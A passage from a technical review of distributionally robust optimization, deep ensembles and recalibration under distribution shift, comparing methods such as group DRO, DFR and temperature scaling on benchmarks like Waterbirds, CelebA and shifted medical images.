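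Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight qᵢ converges to a positive value. CVaR can violate the second condition by giving easy examples a weight of zero. If the loss reaches zero anyway, the endpoint is still the same.

A very wide network moves so little from its starting weights that a linear model approximates it throughout training. The result for networks therefore needs stronger assumptions:

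- The network is fully connected, and its width goes to infinity.
- Its activation function has no sudden changes of slope, which excludes ReLU.
- The output layer's weights start at zero, and both methods start from the same point.
- The gradients of the network's output at the training examples are linearly independent at the start.
- Training uses the squared loss and a small learning rate, each qᵢ settles at a positive value, and nobody stops training early.

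Under these assumptions, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero on any input of bounded size. A weak weight penalty does not help much, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the two sets of predictions differ by at most a multiple of √ε.

Classification with the logistic loss is different because the loss never reaches zero at finite weights, so the weights grow without limit. For a linear classifier, their direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the one with the largest minimum margin, again regardless of qᵢ. Zhai and colleagues cannot extend this result to wide networks without a penalty, because the linear approximation fails as the weights grow. With a weak penalty, they prove that the reweighted network predicts the same class as the maximum-margin solution on inputs where that solution's margin is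 large enough.

A linear model trained on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, illustrates the regression result. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO converged to the same solution. A weight penalty of 0.1 did not change this. With a penalty of 10, the three methods reached different solutions, but the training loss stayed above zero.

The theorem explains the CelebA result well, but it has not been proved for the networks people use. The image network in the Waterbirds test had ReLU activations, finite width and a classification loss, and its 16.9-point gain suggests the weights can still matter after a perfect fit.

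### How to make the groups count

Early stopping and strong weight penalties both keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly, but they add settings to tune. On MultiNLI, the penalty left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

Sagawa and colleagues improved group DRO further by correcting for overfitting in small groups. They add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500, so training pushes the small group's loss lower. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

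Much of the benefit on images comes from sampling each group equally often. With the same tuning as above, balanced sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM. Group sizes do not reliably indicate how hard each group is, and group DRO can adjust the weights during training.

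Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and co-authors, trains the whole network with ERM and then retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. It is fast, and it works if ERM has already produced useful features. In the *SAGE* (2026) comparison, DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.9%) and slightly lower on CelebA (88.3% against 88.9%). A drawback is that the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, which could contain at most 4 × 56 = 224 images if drawn from the Waterbirds training images.

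Zhai and colleagues suggest more fundamental changes, which alter the solution that gradient descent reaches. These include using more training data, better pretraining or a different loss. The loss could demand larger margins for small groups, or it could fall more slowly for confident predictions so that the weights on training examples continue to influence a linear classifier.

### Results on many data sets

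Waterbirds and CelebA have clear groups and one dominant misleading clue. Broader comparisons are much less favourable to DRO. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected data sets with shifts that arise in real applications. Zhai and colleagues report that, on this benchmark and in a separate comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in most cases none of the robust methods improved on ERM, even with early stopping.

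A likely reason is that some of these shifts introduce new environments instead of changing the proportions of existing ones. If a network trains on images from three hospitals and group DRO treats each hospital as a group, the worst case covers every mixture of the three, but not a fourth hospital with a different scanner.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied shifts in group proportions, where DRO should do best. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. The algorithms improved worst-group accuracy for some types of shift but not others. The researchers also found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important performance measures.

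In a partial rerun reported in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), DFR without group labels raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by 16 to 34 points on three of eight data sets, but differed from ERM by at most 3 points in either direction on the other five. The paper also reports results for a stronger ERM network, which alone raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points or more on six of nine data sets. On one of those six, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.6%, almost exactly what DFR had achieved from the weaker network. Some reported gains from robust methods may therefore disappear against a well-trained baseline.

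*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a collection of natural shifts in tabular data. An updated version from 2025 covers 8 data sets, 172 pairs of training and test distributions, more than 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The most common shift was concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label, and the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. This is expected because reweighting cannot produce a new relation between input and label. When that relation changes, doing well on one distribution may require doing worse on another.

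The most recent comparison, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), includes five tabular data sets and methods that do not use the true group labels. XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees, serve as ordinary baselines alongside a small neural network trained with ERM. The scores below are averages over the five data sets, ranked by the worst group:

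| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square DRO | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| XGBoost | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| CatBoost | 72.75 | 45.95 |
| CVaR DRO | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| ERM | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| KL DRO | 69.03 | 43.22 |

Chi-square DRO has the highest worst-group score, 3.2 points above ERM, but loses 2.1 points on the mean. Switching from the neural network to XGBoost gains 1.4 points on the worst group and slightly improves the mean. KL DRO is inconsistent. Its worst-group score was higher than ERM's on an online shopping data set (59.7 against 50.1) but lower on a credit default data set (19.4 against 28.5).

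*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its new DRO method, ALSO, outperformed both standard training and earlier DRO methods on most of 14 tabular data sets. The method's designers deliberately chose data sets with features such as large shifts or unbalanced classes, so the results are better evidence that DRO can help in suitable cases than that it usually does.

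*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared group DRO and DFR on images with methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. The conditions were deliberately hard, with little data, a very strong misleading clue and few examples of the rare groups. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds copies of the training images altered to remove the misleading correlation. Bender and co-authors introduced that method in 2023, so an independent test would be valuable.

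### How much depends on group labels?

Many methods that claim to need no group labels for training still use them in the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop. One is Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network with ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with extra weight on those examples. *SAGE* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them. The average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases, so an ordinary validation score would not reveal the difference.

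Training against the worst individual examples is not a reliable substitute for using groups. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) used data from WILDS to test a loss that mixes the average with a smooth version of the maximum over examples. Without a separate term for groups, the loss reached an average accuracy of 89.9% but a worst-group accuracy of only 18.5%, even though its strength was chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

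CVaR does better on Waterbirds, where *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% without group labels, with a spread of 7.1 points between runs. In a harder version, the background matches the bird in every training image, so CVaR has no waterbirds on land to give more weight to, and it reached only 58.0%.

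Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class, which requires only class labels, was a surprisingly effective criterion for choosing a model. In the CelebA example, a network that misclassifies blond men loses accuracy on the blond class, so the criterion can detect part of the problem. It would miss a failure on a group too small to noticeably affect its class's accuracy.

Even with group labels, the rarest group may have too few validation examples to measure accuracy reliably. If it has 20 images and the network's true accuracy on that group is 80%, chance alone gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made both model selection and tuning unreliable. Labelling groups by hand is often impractical, and the automatic method they tried struggled with complex clues and very small groups.

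The best tuning criterion depends on the amount of data and the number of groups. In experiments with 26,000 training examples, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for the worst group improved results for that group. With 260 examples, it could make them worse, and tuning for the overall loss was often more reliable. With four or more groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) obtained better worst-group accuracy on the test data by tuning for the average of the three worst groups than by tuning for the single worst group. With eight groups, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy.

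Correct labels can also become outdated if a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rarest Waterbirds group, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that the data within each group stays the same. The paper's method also allows for changes within groups, and it lost less accuracy.

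### Outliers and wrong labels

DRO over individual examples gives extra weight to wrong labels as well as to rare cases. Suppose 1% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong, or about 48 images. CVaR at α = 0.01 puts all its weight on the 48 images with the highest losses, and all of them could be mislabelled. KL DRO gives every image some weight, but the weights grow exponentially with the loss, so a few bad labels can dominate the objective.

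Group DRO is less exposed to wrong labels because it averages the losses within each group. One mislabelled image among the 56 waterbirds on land gets 1/56 of the group's weight. Many wrong labels in a small group do more damage, because they raise the group's average loss, which shifts weight to it from the other groups.

DORO, an outlier-robust form of DRO that Zhai and colleagues mention, discards a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses, then applies CVaR or another DRO objective to the rest. In the earlier example, the four X-rays had losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3, and CVaR for the worst half was 0.85. If the loss of 1.3 comes from a wrong label, discarding it lowers the CVaR to 0.33 and removes the distortion. But if that X-ray shows a child whose disease was correctly diagnosed, DORO has discarded a patient whom worst-case training should help. The user cannot tell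 the two cases apart from the loss alone, so they have to estimate how many labels are wrong.

Labelling errors in Waterbirds also complicate the evaluation, so *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* includes a corrected version of the dataset. With the corrected labels, group DRO, as expected, did better on the original mix of species than on the changed one.

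### Adversarial training on corrupted images

The interpolation argument applies only to methods that leave the training examples unchanged. Adversarial training alters the inputs, so it can produce a different network even if the training loss reaches zero. Hanselle and colleagues compared the two approaches by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and testing it on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same kind of photographs with 19 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects. Their version of Wasserstein DRO is in practice adversarial training with PGD.

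The table shows how each method's error rate, in per cent, depends on which images were used to choose its settings. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Method | Clean images | Other types of corruption | Same type of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| KL reweighting | 26.0 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 25.0 | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
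| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 14.2 |

Wasserstein DRO cut the error by 5.6 points even with settings chosen on clean images, whereas KL reweighting made little difference. But when Hanselle and colleagues also used clean images to choose the method, the selected models had an error of 24.4%, barely better than ERM. A user without corrupted images might therefore not choose the method that works best on them.

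When validation images with other types of corruption were available, combining methods reduced the error from 16.7% for the best single method to 14.8% for the selected combination. Combinations of three methods gave the best results, and adding more methods did not improve them.

This is good evidence that adversarial training can help with changes other than deliberate attacks, but not that it helps with natural shift in general. Adding blur or noise in software doesn't change the objects or their labels, while data from a new hospital may differ in patients, diseases and labelling rules. Even on the artificial corruptions, individual robust methods raised accuracy for some types and lowered it for others.

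## How well do ensembles and recalibration hold up under shift on their own?

Ensembles usually stay better calibrated under shift than their individual members. Temperature scaling fitted on in-distribution data often corrects little of the overconfidence that a shift causes. Both methods work with ordinary training and need no group labels, so combining them with DRO is worth the extra work only if the combination does better than they do on their own.

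*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. According to the summary of its results in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), post-hoc calibration, which corrects confidence after training, "falls short" under shift, while ensembles retain their calibration.

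### Recalibration on familiar data

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same weakness in newer networks when it tested pretrained models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling on clear images barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. This is unsurprising because a network that is already well calibrated on clear images gets a temperature close to 1, whatever its confidence on cloudy ones. Ensembles helped, but a large error remained.

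Temperature scaling does better when a network's overconfidence on familiar images partly carries over to new ones. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers on subtypes missing from the training data, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Scaling cut the ECE on unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the data set. In the best case it fell from 19.3% to 8.3%, which was still about six times the 1.4% on familiar subtypes.

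Recalibration can also make uncertainty estimates worse. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) applied isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from stated to actual uncertainty, to ensembles that model atoms. When the energies lay outside the training range, the calibration error of the total uncertainty rose from 1.64 to 6.42 under one training scheme and from 2.97 to 8.11 under another. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) used ensembles to estimate blood pressure from optical pulse signals. Recalibrating them usually helped a little, but was unstable on one external data set for ensembles trained with squared error.

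### A test on eight tasks with real shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues ran a much broader test on eight image tasks. Besides the chest X-rays described earlier, these include mammograms from new scanners, tissue slides with different staining, retinal images from other countries, and drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs.

They trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. For medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a fifth. Using five training losses, they produced 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones, 420 in total.

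The five losses were:

- cross-entropy;
- label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to all classes, so that with two classes the target becomes 0.975 instead of 1;
- entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain predictions;
- label smoothing and entropy regularisation together;
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

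None of these is DRO or adversarial training, so the study does not show how either would compare.

The researchers combined the losses with ten post-hoc calibrators. For single networks under shift, the most effective calibrators used a small set of texture photographs unrelated to any of the tasks. They added these images to the calibration set, with equal target probabilities for all classes. Adding about 10% as many texture images as there were ordinary calibration images gave a good compromise on most data sets.

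Irrelevant images can help by raising the fitted temperature. Suppose a network with two classes has a confidence of 0.9 on every image and is right on 90% of those from hospital A. Temperature scaling on hospital A's X-rays leaves it unchanged. Adding one texture with a target of 0.5 for every ten X-rays lowers the average target to (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1 = 0.86, so the fitted temperature rises to 1.19 and every confidence falls to 0.86. If accuracy at hospital B is 75%, the gap between confidence and accuracy there shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11, but a gap of 0.04 appears at hospital A.

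Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several data sets, including the chest X-rays. The calibrators did not differ significantly from one another once they were given the textures. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as an energy-based method designed for shift, which sets a separate temperature for each image. Another specialised method, which adjusts the temperature according to an image's distance from familiar images, had little effect on many data sets and made calibration worse on some.

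Without post-hoc calibration, label smoothing and entropy regularisation worked best in combination. For networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. Neither technique was as consistent alone. On two photograph datasets, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. After post-hoc calibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy, so a team that plans to recalibrate has little reason to change the loss.

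Fine-tuned foundation models were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Model size does not explain the difference, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and an architecture of the same size did better when it started from pretrained weights.

The study also averaged random combinations of three trained networks. These ensembles were better calibrated than their members under shift, whichever calibrator was used. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging, without the textures, worked best. Adding the textures often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted images, probably because averaging already lowers confidence.

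### Why the order of calibration and averaging matters

Suppose three networks each assign a probability of 0.8 to their chosen label on every X-ray, and each is right 80% of the time, so all three are perfectly calibrated. If their mistakes are independent, they all agree on 52% of the X-rays. Their average confidence on these is 0.8, but they are right 98.5% of the time, because they are rarely all wrong together. On the other 48%, two networks agree and the third gives their label a probability of only 0.2. The average confidence is then (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble has an accuracy of 0.90 and an average confidence of only 0.70.

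Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a general version for two classes. They subtract the average of p(1 − p) from the Brier score, where p is the predicted probability of one class. The result is zero for a calibrated network and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging networks lowers this score by the mean squared difference between their predictions, taken over all pairs:

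score of the average = average score − Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

Here wᵢ is the weight of network i. In the example, the score falls from 0 to −0.077. Any disagreement between calibrated networks therefore makes their average prediction underconfident.

In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of single networks from 9.8% to 2.1%, but averaging these calibrated networks raised it to 13.2%. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave 3.4%. Accuracy was 78.4% with either order, compared with 70.8% for a single network. They therefore recommend averaging first, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues found the opposite order best under shift.

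Both recommendations can be right, depending on the size of the shift. In the three-network example, fitting a temperature after averaging gives T = 0.31, which raises the ensemble's confidence to match its accuracy at hospital A. Each cell of the table gives confidence, then accuracy, when a shift lowers each member's accuracy but leaves its confidence at 0.8 and its mistakes independent.

| Method | Hospital A | Small shift | Large shift |
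|---|---|---|---|
| One calibrated network | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.60 |
| Calibrate, then average | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.65 |
| Average, then calibrate | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.84, 0.65 |

Averaging the members' predictions lowers the ensemble's confidence. Under the large shift, this almost exactly offsets the members' overconfidence, and calibrating after averaging removes the offset. Under the small shift, averaging lowers confidence too much, so it is better to calibrate after averaging than before.

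Rahaman and Thiery also tested networks trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using test images with added noise. Averaging first and then calibrating gave an ECE of 1.65%, compared with 15.13% for the uncalibrated ensemble and 6.57% for single networks. They did not report results for calibrating first and then averaging in this test. The noise lowered single-network accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the "small shift" column.

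A single temperature cannot make an ensemble more confident where its members agree and less confident where they differ. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore fits two numbers, c₁ and c₂, on held-out data. It divides each member's logits by c₁, then multiplies each member's deviation from the mean of these scaled logits by c₂. Suppose the logit for disease minus the logit for health is 3 for one member and 1 for the other. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, these values become 4 and 0, and the average probability of disease falls from 0.84 to 0.74. If both values were 2, the same c₁ and c₂ would leave the probability unchanged.

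On text classification, this reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with other calibration methods. But held-out data from hospital A may contain few inputs on which the ensemble members disagree strongly, so choosing c₂ on that data may give a poor value for hospital B.

### How data augmentation can harm an ensemble

Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) can also lower confidence. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that Mixup made ensembles worse calibrated on familiar images, although it improves the calibration of a single overconfident network. Mixup's blended labels make each member less confident, and averaging lowers confidence again. Label smoothing caused the same problem.

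AugMix, which combines several altered versions of one image and keeps its label, did not. The table compares CIFAR-100 results for a kind of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources and whose four members share most of their weights. All figures are percentages.

| Augmentation | Familiar images: accuracy, ECE | Corrupted images: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 83.57, 2.96 | 67.12, 7.1 |
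| AugMix and Mixup | 83.77, 4.19 | 69.26, 4.8 |
| AugMix and selective Mixup | 83.74, 2.35 | 68.71, 4.4 |

Adding Mixup to an ensemble raised its ECE on familiar images but lowered it on corrupted ones, where the ensemble would otherwise have been overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues similarly found that ensembles trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks before post-hoc calibration, but often had a higher ECE on familiar images.

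The selective version, designed by Wen and colleagues, compares confidence with accuracy for each class on validation images after every epoch. It applies Mixup only to classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. This kept most of the accuracy gain and had the lowest ECE on both familiar and corrupted images. Temperature scaling improved the selective version further on familiar images but not on corrupted ones.

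Augmentation can also make ensemble members differ. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trained each member with a different augmentation, mixed in some unaltered images, and improved both accuracy and calibration on familiar and shifted data. The risk to ensembles therefore comes mainly from methods that soften the labels, not from augmentation in general.

### Would one larger network do as well?

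An ensemble takes several times as much compute to train and run as one of its members, so a fair comparison should include a larger single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. An ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two approaches also tended to improve the same predictions, as their improvements over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones.

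They then tested whether ensembles do better under shift than their performance on familiar data would predict. They used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks to estimate the usual relationship between performance on familiar and shifted data. Ensembles followed the same relationship for accuracy, Brier score and a squared form of calibration error. The test did not work for ECE, because a single network's ECE on familiar images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones.

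Abe and colleagues also questioned the idea that disagreement reveals shift. They calculated disagreement in the same way as mutual information, but replaced entropy with 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. For the earlier pair of members with disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' own average uncertainty. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as expected. But when shifted and familiar images had the same average member uncertainty, members disagreed almost equally on both. The extra disagreement on shifted images therefore came with higher uncertainty in the individual networks' own predictions.

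Roschewitz and colleagues compared each ensemble with its own members, so the benefit they found is consistent with these results. Abe and colleagues also confirm that benefit and acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their shifted images contained the same classes as the training data, so the tests do not show how ensemble members would perform on images outside those classes, such as an X-ray of a hand.

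### When all members learn the same misleading feature

The large-shift column in the earlier table depends on the three networks making independent mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, and averaging changes nothing. The ensemble then has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.60, the same as each member.

Ensemble members are likely to make the same mistakes when the training data contain a misleading clue that is easy to learn. Suppose nearly all bedside X-rays at hospital A show diseased lungs and carry a printed marker. Five networks that start from different random weights can all learn to associate the marker with disease, because doing so lowers each network's training loss. If hospital B prints the marker on every image, all five may assign a healthy patient a 95% probability of disease, so the doctor would see no disagreement between them that could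 signal an error. Adding more members trained the same way would not help, and neither would recalibrating on data from hospital A, where the marker does predict disease.

The Waterbirds results above show how strong this agreement can be. With early stopping, ERM was right on only 6.7% of the worst group. If five networks each had that accuracy, all five would be wrong on at least 100 − 5 × 6.7 = 66.5% of the group's images, even if no two were ever right on the same image. Because there are only two labels, they would all give the same wrong answer on those images.

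### Judging errors and uncertainty together

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic about ensembles. They assume that the members learn different misleading correlations, so averaging their predictions partly cancels the effects. Their three data sets cover weather forecasting, machine translation and vehicle motion prediction, all with shifts from real services.

They argue that accuracy and shift detection should be tested together, because a model can be accurate on some shifted inputs, which then need no warning, and can fail on rare inputs that resemble the training data. Their main measure is the area under an error-retention curve, which shows the average error that would remain if a person replaced more and more of the model's predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain. A smaller area is better.

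For example, suppose four temperature forecasts have squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the mean is 3. If the worst forecast is also the most uncertain, replacing it lowers the mean to 0.75, and the area under the curve is 0.75. If the worst forecast is the least uncertain, the first replacement lowers the mean only to 2.75, and the area is 2.25. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases, but the uncertainty estimates are much more useful in the first.

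The weather models were trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates, collected between September and early April, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between May and July. Each ensemble consisted of ten CatBoost decision-tree models, so the results may not carry over to neural networks. On precipitation type, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 44.5% for single models and from 68.2% to 46.7% for ensembles. Averaging added about 2 points but did not prevent the drop.

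Ensembles improved the uncertainty estimates more than the accuracy of the predictions, especially for temperature. On familiar and shifted temperature data combined, they reduced the mean squared error by about 14% and the area under the error-retention curve by 42%, from 2.320 to 1.335, so most of the reduction in area came from ranking the forecasts better by uncertainty. For precipitation, the error rate fell by 4% and the area by 9%.

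Different scores were best for detecting shift and for finding errors. On precipitation data, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the ensemble's members, separated shifted from familiar data with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the ensemble's confidence. But confidence was slightly better at identifying which predictions were good enough to keep, scoring 58.2% to mutual information's 57.0%. The higher AUROC also shows that disagreement can carry information that confidence lacks, at least for decision trees. Abe and colleagues caution that their own findings may not apply to decision trees.

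## Does robust training make a network's confidence more reliable?

Robust training usually makes a single network less confident. This improves calibration under a shift that would otherwise leave the network overconfident, but it can also make the network underconfident, especially on familiar data.

### Why a worst-case objective favours caution

Suppose some bedside and standard X-rays look identical. Among patients whose X-rays have this appearance, 80% of those X-rayed at the bedside are ill, but only 20% of the others. At hospital A, 5% of these patients were X-rayed at the bedside, so 23% of the whole group is ill. A network trained by ERM on plenty of data from hospital A would give each of these patients a 0.23 probability of disease.

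Group DRO applied to these patients gives a different answer. Its worst case covers every mixture of the two groups, so the share p of ill patients can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If the network predicts q, its expected cross-entropy, also called log loss, is

−p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, the loss is 1 bit whatever the mixture. A lower q raises the loss above 1 bit when p = 0.8, and a higher q does so when p = 0.2. The prediction q = 0.5 therefore has the lowest worst-case loss.

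This is also the highest-entropy probability in the range. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that, under very general conditions, if the set of possible distributions is closed and convex, the best worst-case prediction under log loss is the member of the set with maximum entropy. With two classes, that is the probability closest to 0.5, so if p could lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the best worst-case prediction would be 0.6.

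The proof is short when the set contains every distribution with given averages of some quantities t(y):

1. Under mild conditions, the set contains a distribution p* in which the probability of y is proportional to exp(α·t(y)), for some vector α.
2. The log loss of predicting p* is a constant minus α·t(y). All distributions in the set have the same average of t, so they all give p* the same expected loss, which equals the entropy of p*.
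3. If p* is the true distribution, any other prediction has a higher expected loss, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. No other prediction can therefore have a lower worst case.
4. The entropy of a distribution is the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve under it. For each distribution in the set, this is at most the loss of p*, so p* has the maximum entropy.

A cautious prediction need not be calibrated. At hospital A, the group DRO prediction of 0.5 is 0.27 too high for the patients in the example. If 40% of such patients at hospital B are bedside patients, then 44% of such patients there are ill. The group DRO prediction is then only 0.06 too high, while the ERM prediction of 0.23 is 0.21 too low. Group DRO is calibrated only if the two groups are equally common. Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure of group DRO, cannot detect these errors because it depends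 only on the predicted labels.

Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether to use maximum entropy in practice, and they warn that all minimax approaches have their own problems.

### How far reweighting lowers confidence

For DRO with a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate the loss of confidence exactly in an ideal case. Minimising the entropic risk is the same as minimising the average of exp(ℓ/λ). If a share p of the patients with a certain X-ray appearance are ill and the network predicts q, their contribution is

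p q^(−1/λ) + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(−1/λ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(λ/(λ + 1))

A model that can represent any function can solve this separately for every appearance. With unlimited data, KL DRO therefore has the same effect as ERM followed by temperature scaling with T = 1 + 1/λ. The predicted labels stay the same, which agrees with the result of Hu and colleagues described earlier.

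Suppose an ERM network has a confidence of 0.90 on every image but is 90% accurate at hospital A and 75% accurate at hospital B. The table shows how KL DRO would affect its confidence.

| Training | Confidence | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.90 | Calibrated | 0.15 too high |
| KL DRO, λ = 3 | 0.84 | 0.06 too low | 0.09 too high |
| KL DRO, λ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 too low | Calibrated |
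| KL DRO, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.22 too low | 0.07 too low |

The right λ makes the network perfectly calibrated at hospital B, but a stronger penalty on uneven losses overcorrects. Recalibrating on held-out images from hospital A would bring the confidence back to 0.90 and remove the benefit. Real networks can differ greatly from this idealised case, because reweighting may have little effect on a network that fits nearly all its training labels.

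### Lowering confidence where training images are rare

A single temperature lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. In *Learning Calibrated Uncertainties for Domain Shift*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) use the maximum-entropy argument to derive a different adjustment for each image. Their adversary chooses label probabilities for hospital B's images to raise the log loss on them. Its only constraint is that, on hospital A's images, its probabilities must give the same feature totals for each label as the real labels do.

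Write φ(x) for the features that the network computes from image x, and θ_y for the output weights of class y, so that the usual logit is θ_y·φ(x). The best prediction is the one with maximum entropy at hospital B that satisfies the constraint at hospital A. In the Lagrangian, the entropy of the prediction for x has weight Q(x), and the constraint has weight P(x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

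probability of y ∝ exp( (P(x)/Q(x)) × θ_y·φ(x) )

This is an ordinary softmax with every logit multiplied by the density ratio P(x)/Q(x). If two classes have logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at a ratio of 1. For an image four times as common at hospital B as at hospital A, the ratio is 0.25 and the confidence falls to 0.62. If the image is instead four times as common at hospital A, the confidence rises to 0.9997, which could create overconfidence where there was none.

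A second network estimates the ratio by learning to tell the two hospitals' images apart. If it is trained on equal numbers from each and assigns an image a 20% probability of coming from hospital A, the estimated ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Earlier methods of this type estimated the ratio in advance, which is difficult for images. Wang, Yu and colleagues train the two networks together and use the disease classifier's loss to update both.

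The method needs unlabelled images from hospital B during training, so a third hospital would require a new training run. It also assumes covariate shift.

The full method also has a setting r, between 0 and 1, that discourages overconfident predictions. At test time, it divides the adjusted logits by 1 + r, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1 + r. Some of the improvement could therefore come from lower overall confidence rather than from the density ratio.

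Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on Office31 and Office-Home, which contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources, and on VisDA2017, where the training images are computer-generated and the test images are real. The method was better calibrated than ERM and temperature scaling on all three datasets, but tended to be underconfident.

They also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs with the same classes. The table groups the test images by the share of human annotators who recognised the object and gives the ECE for each group.

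| Share of annotators who recognised the object | ERM | Temperature scaling | Density-ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.269 | 0.262 | 0.013 |
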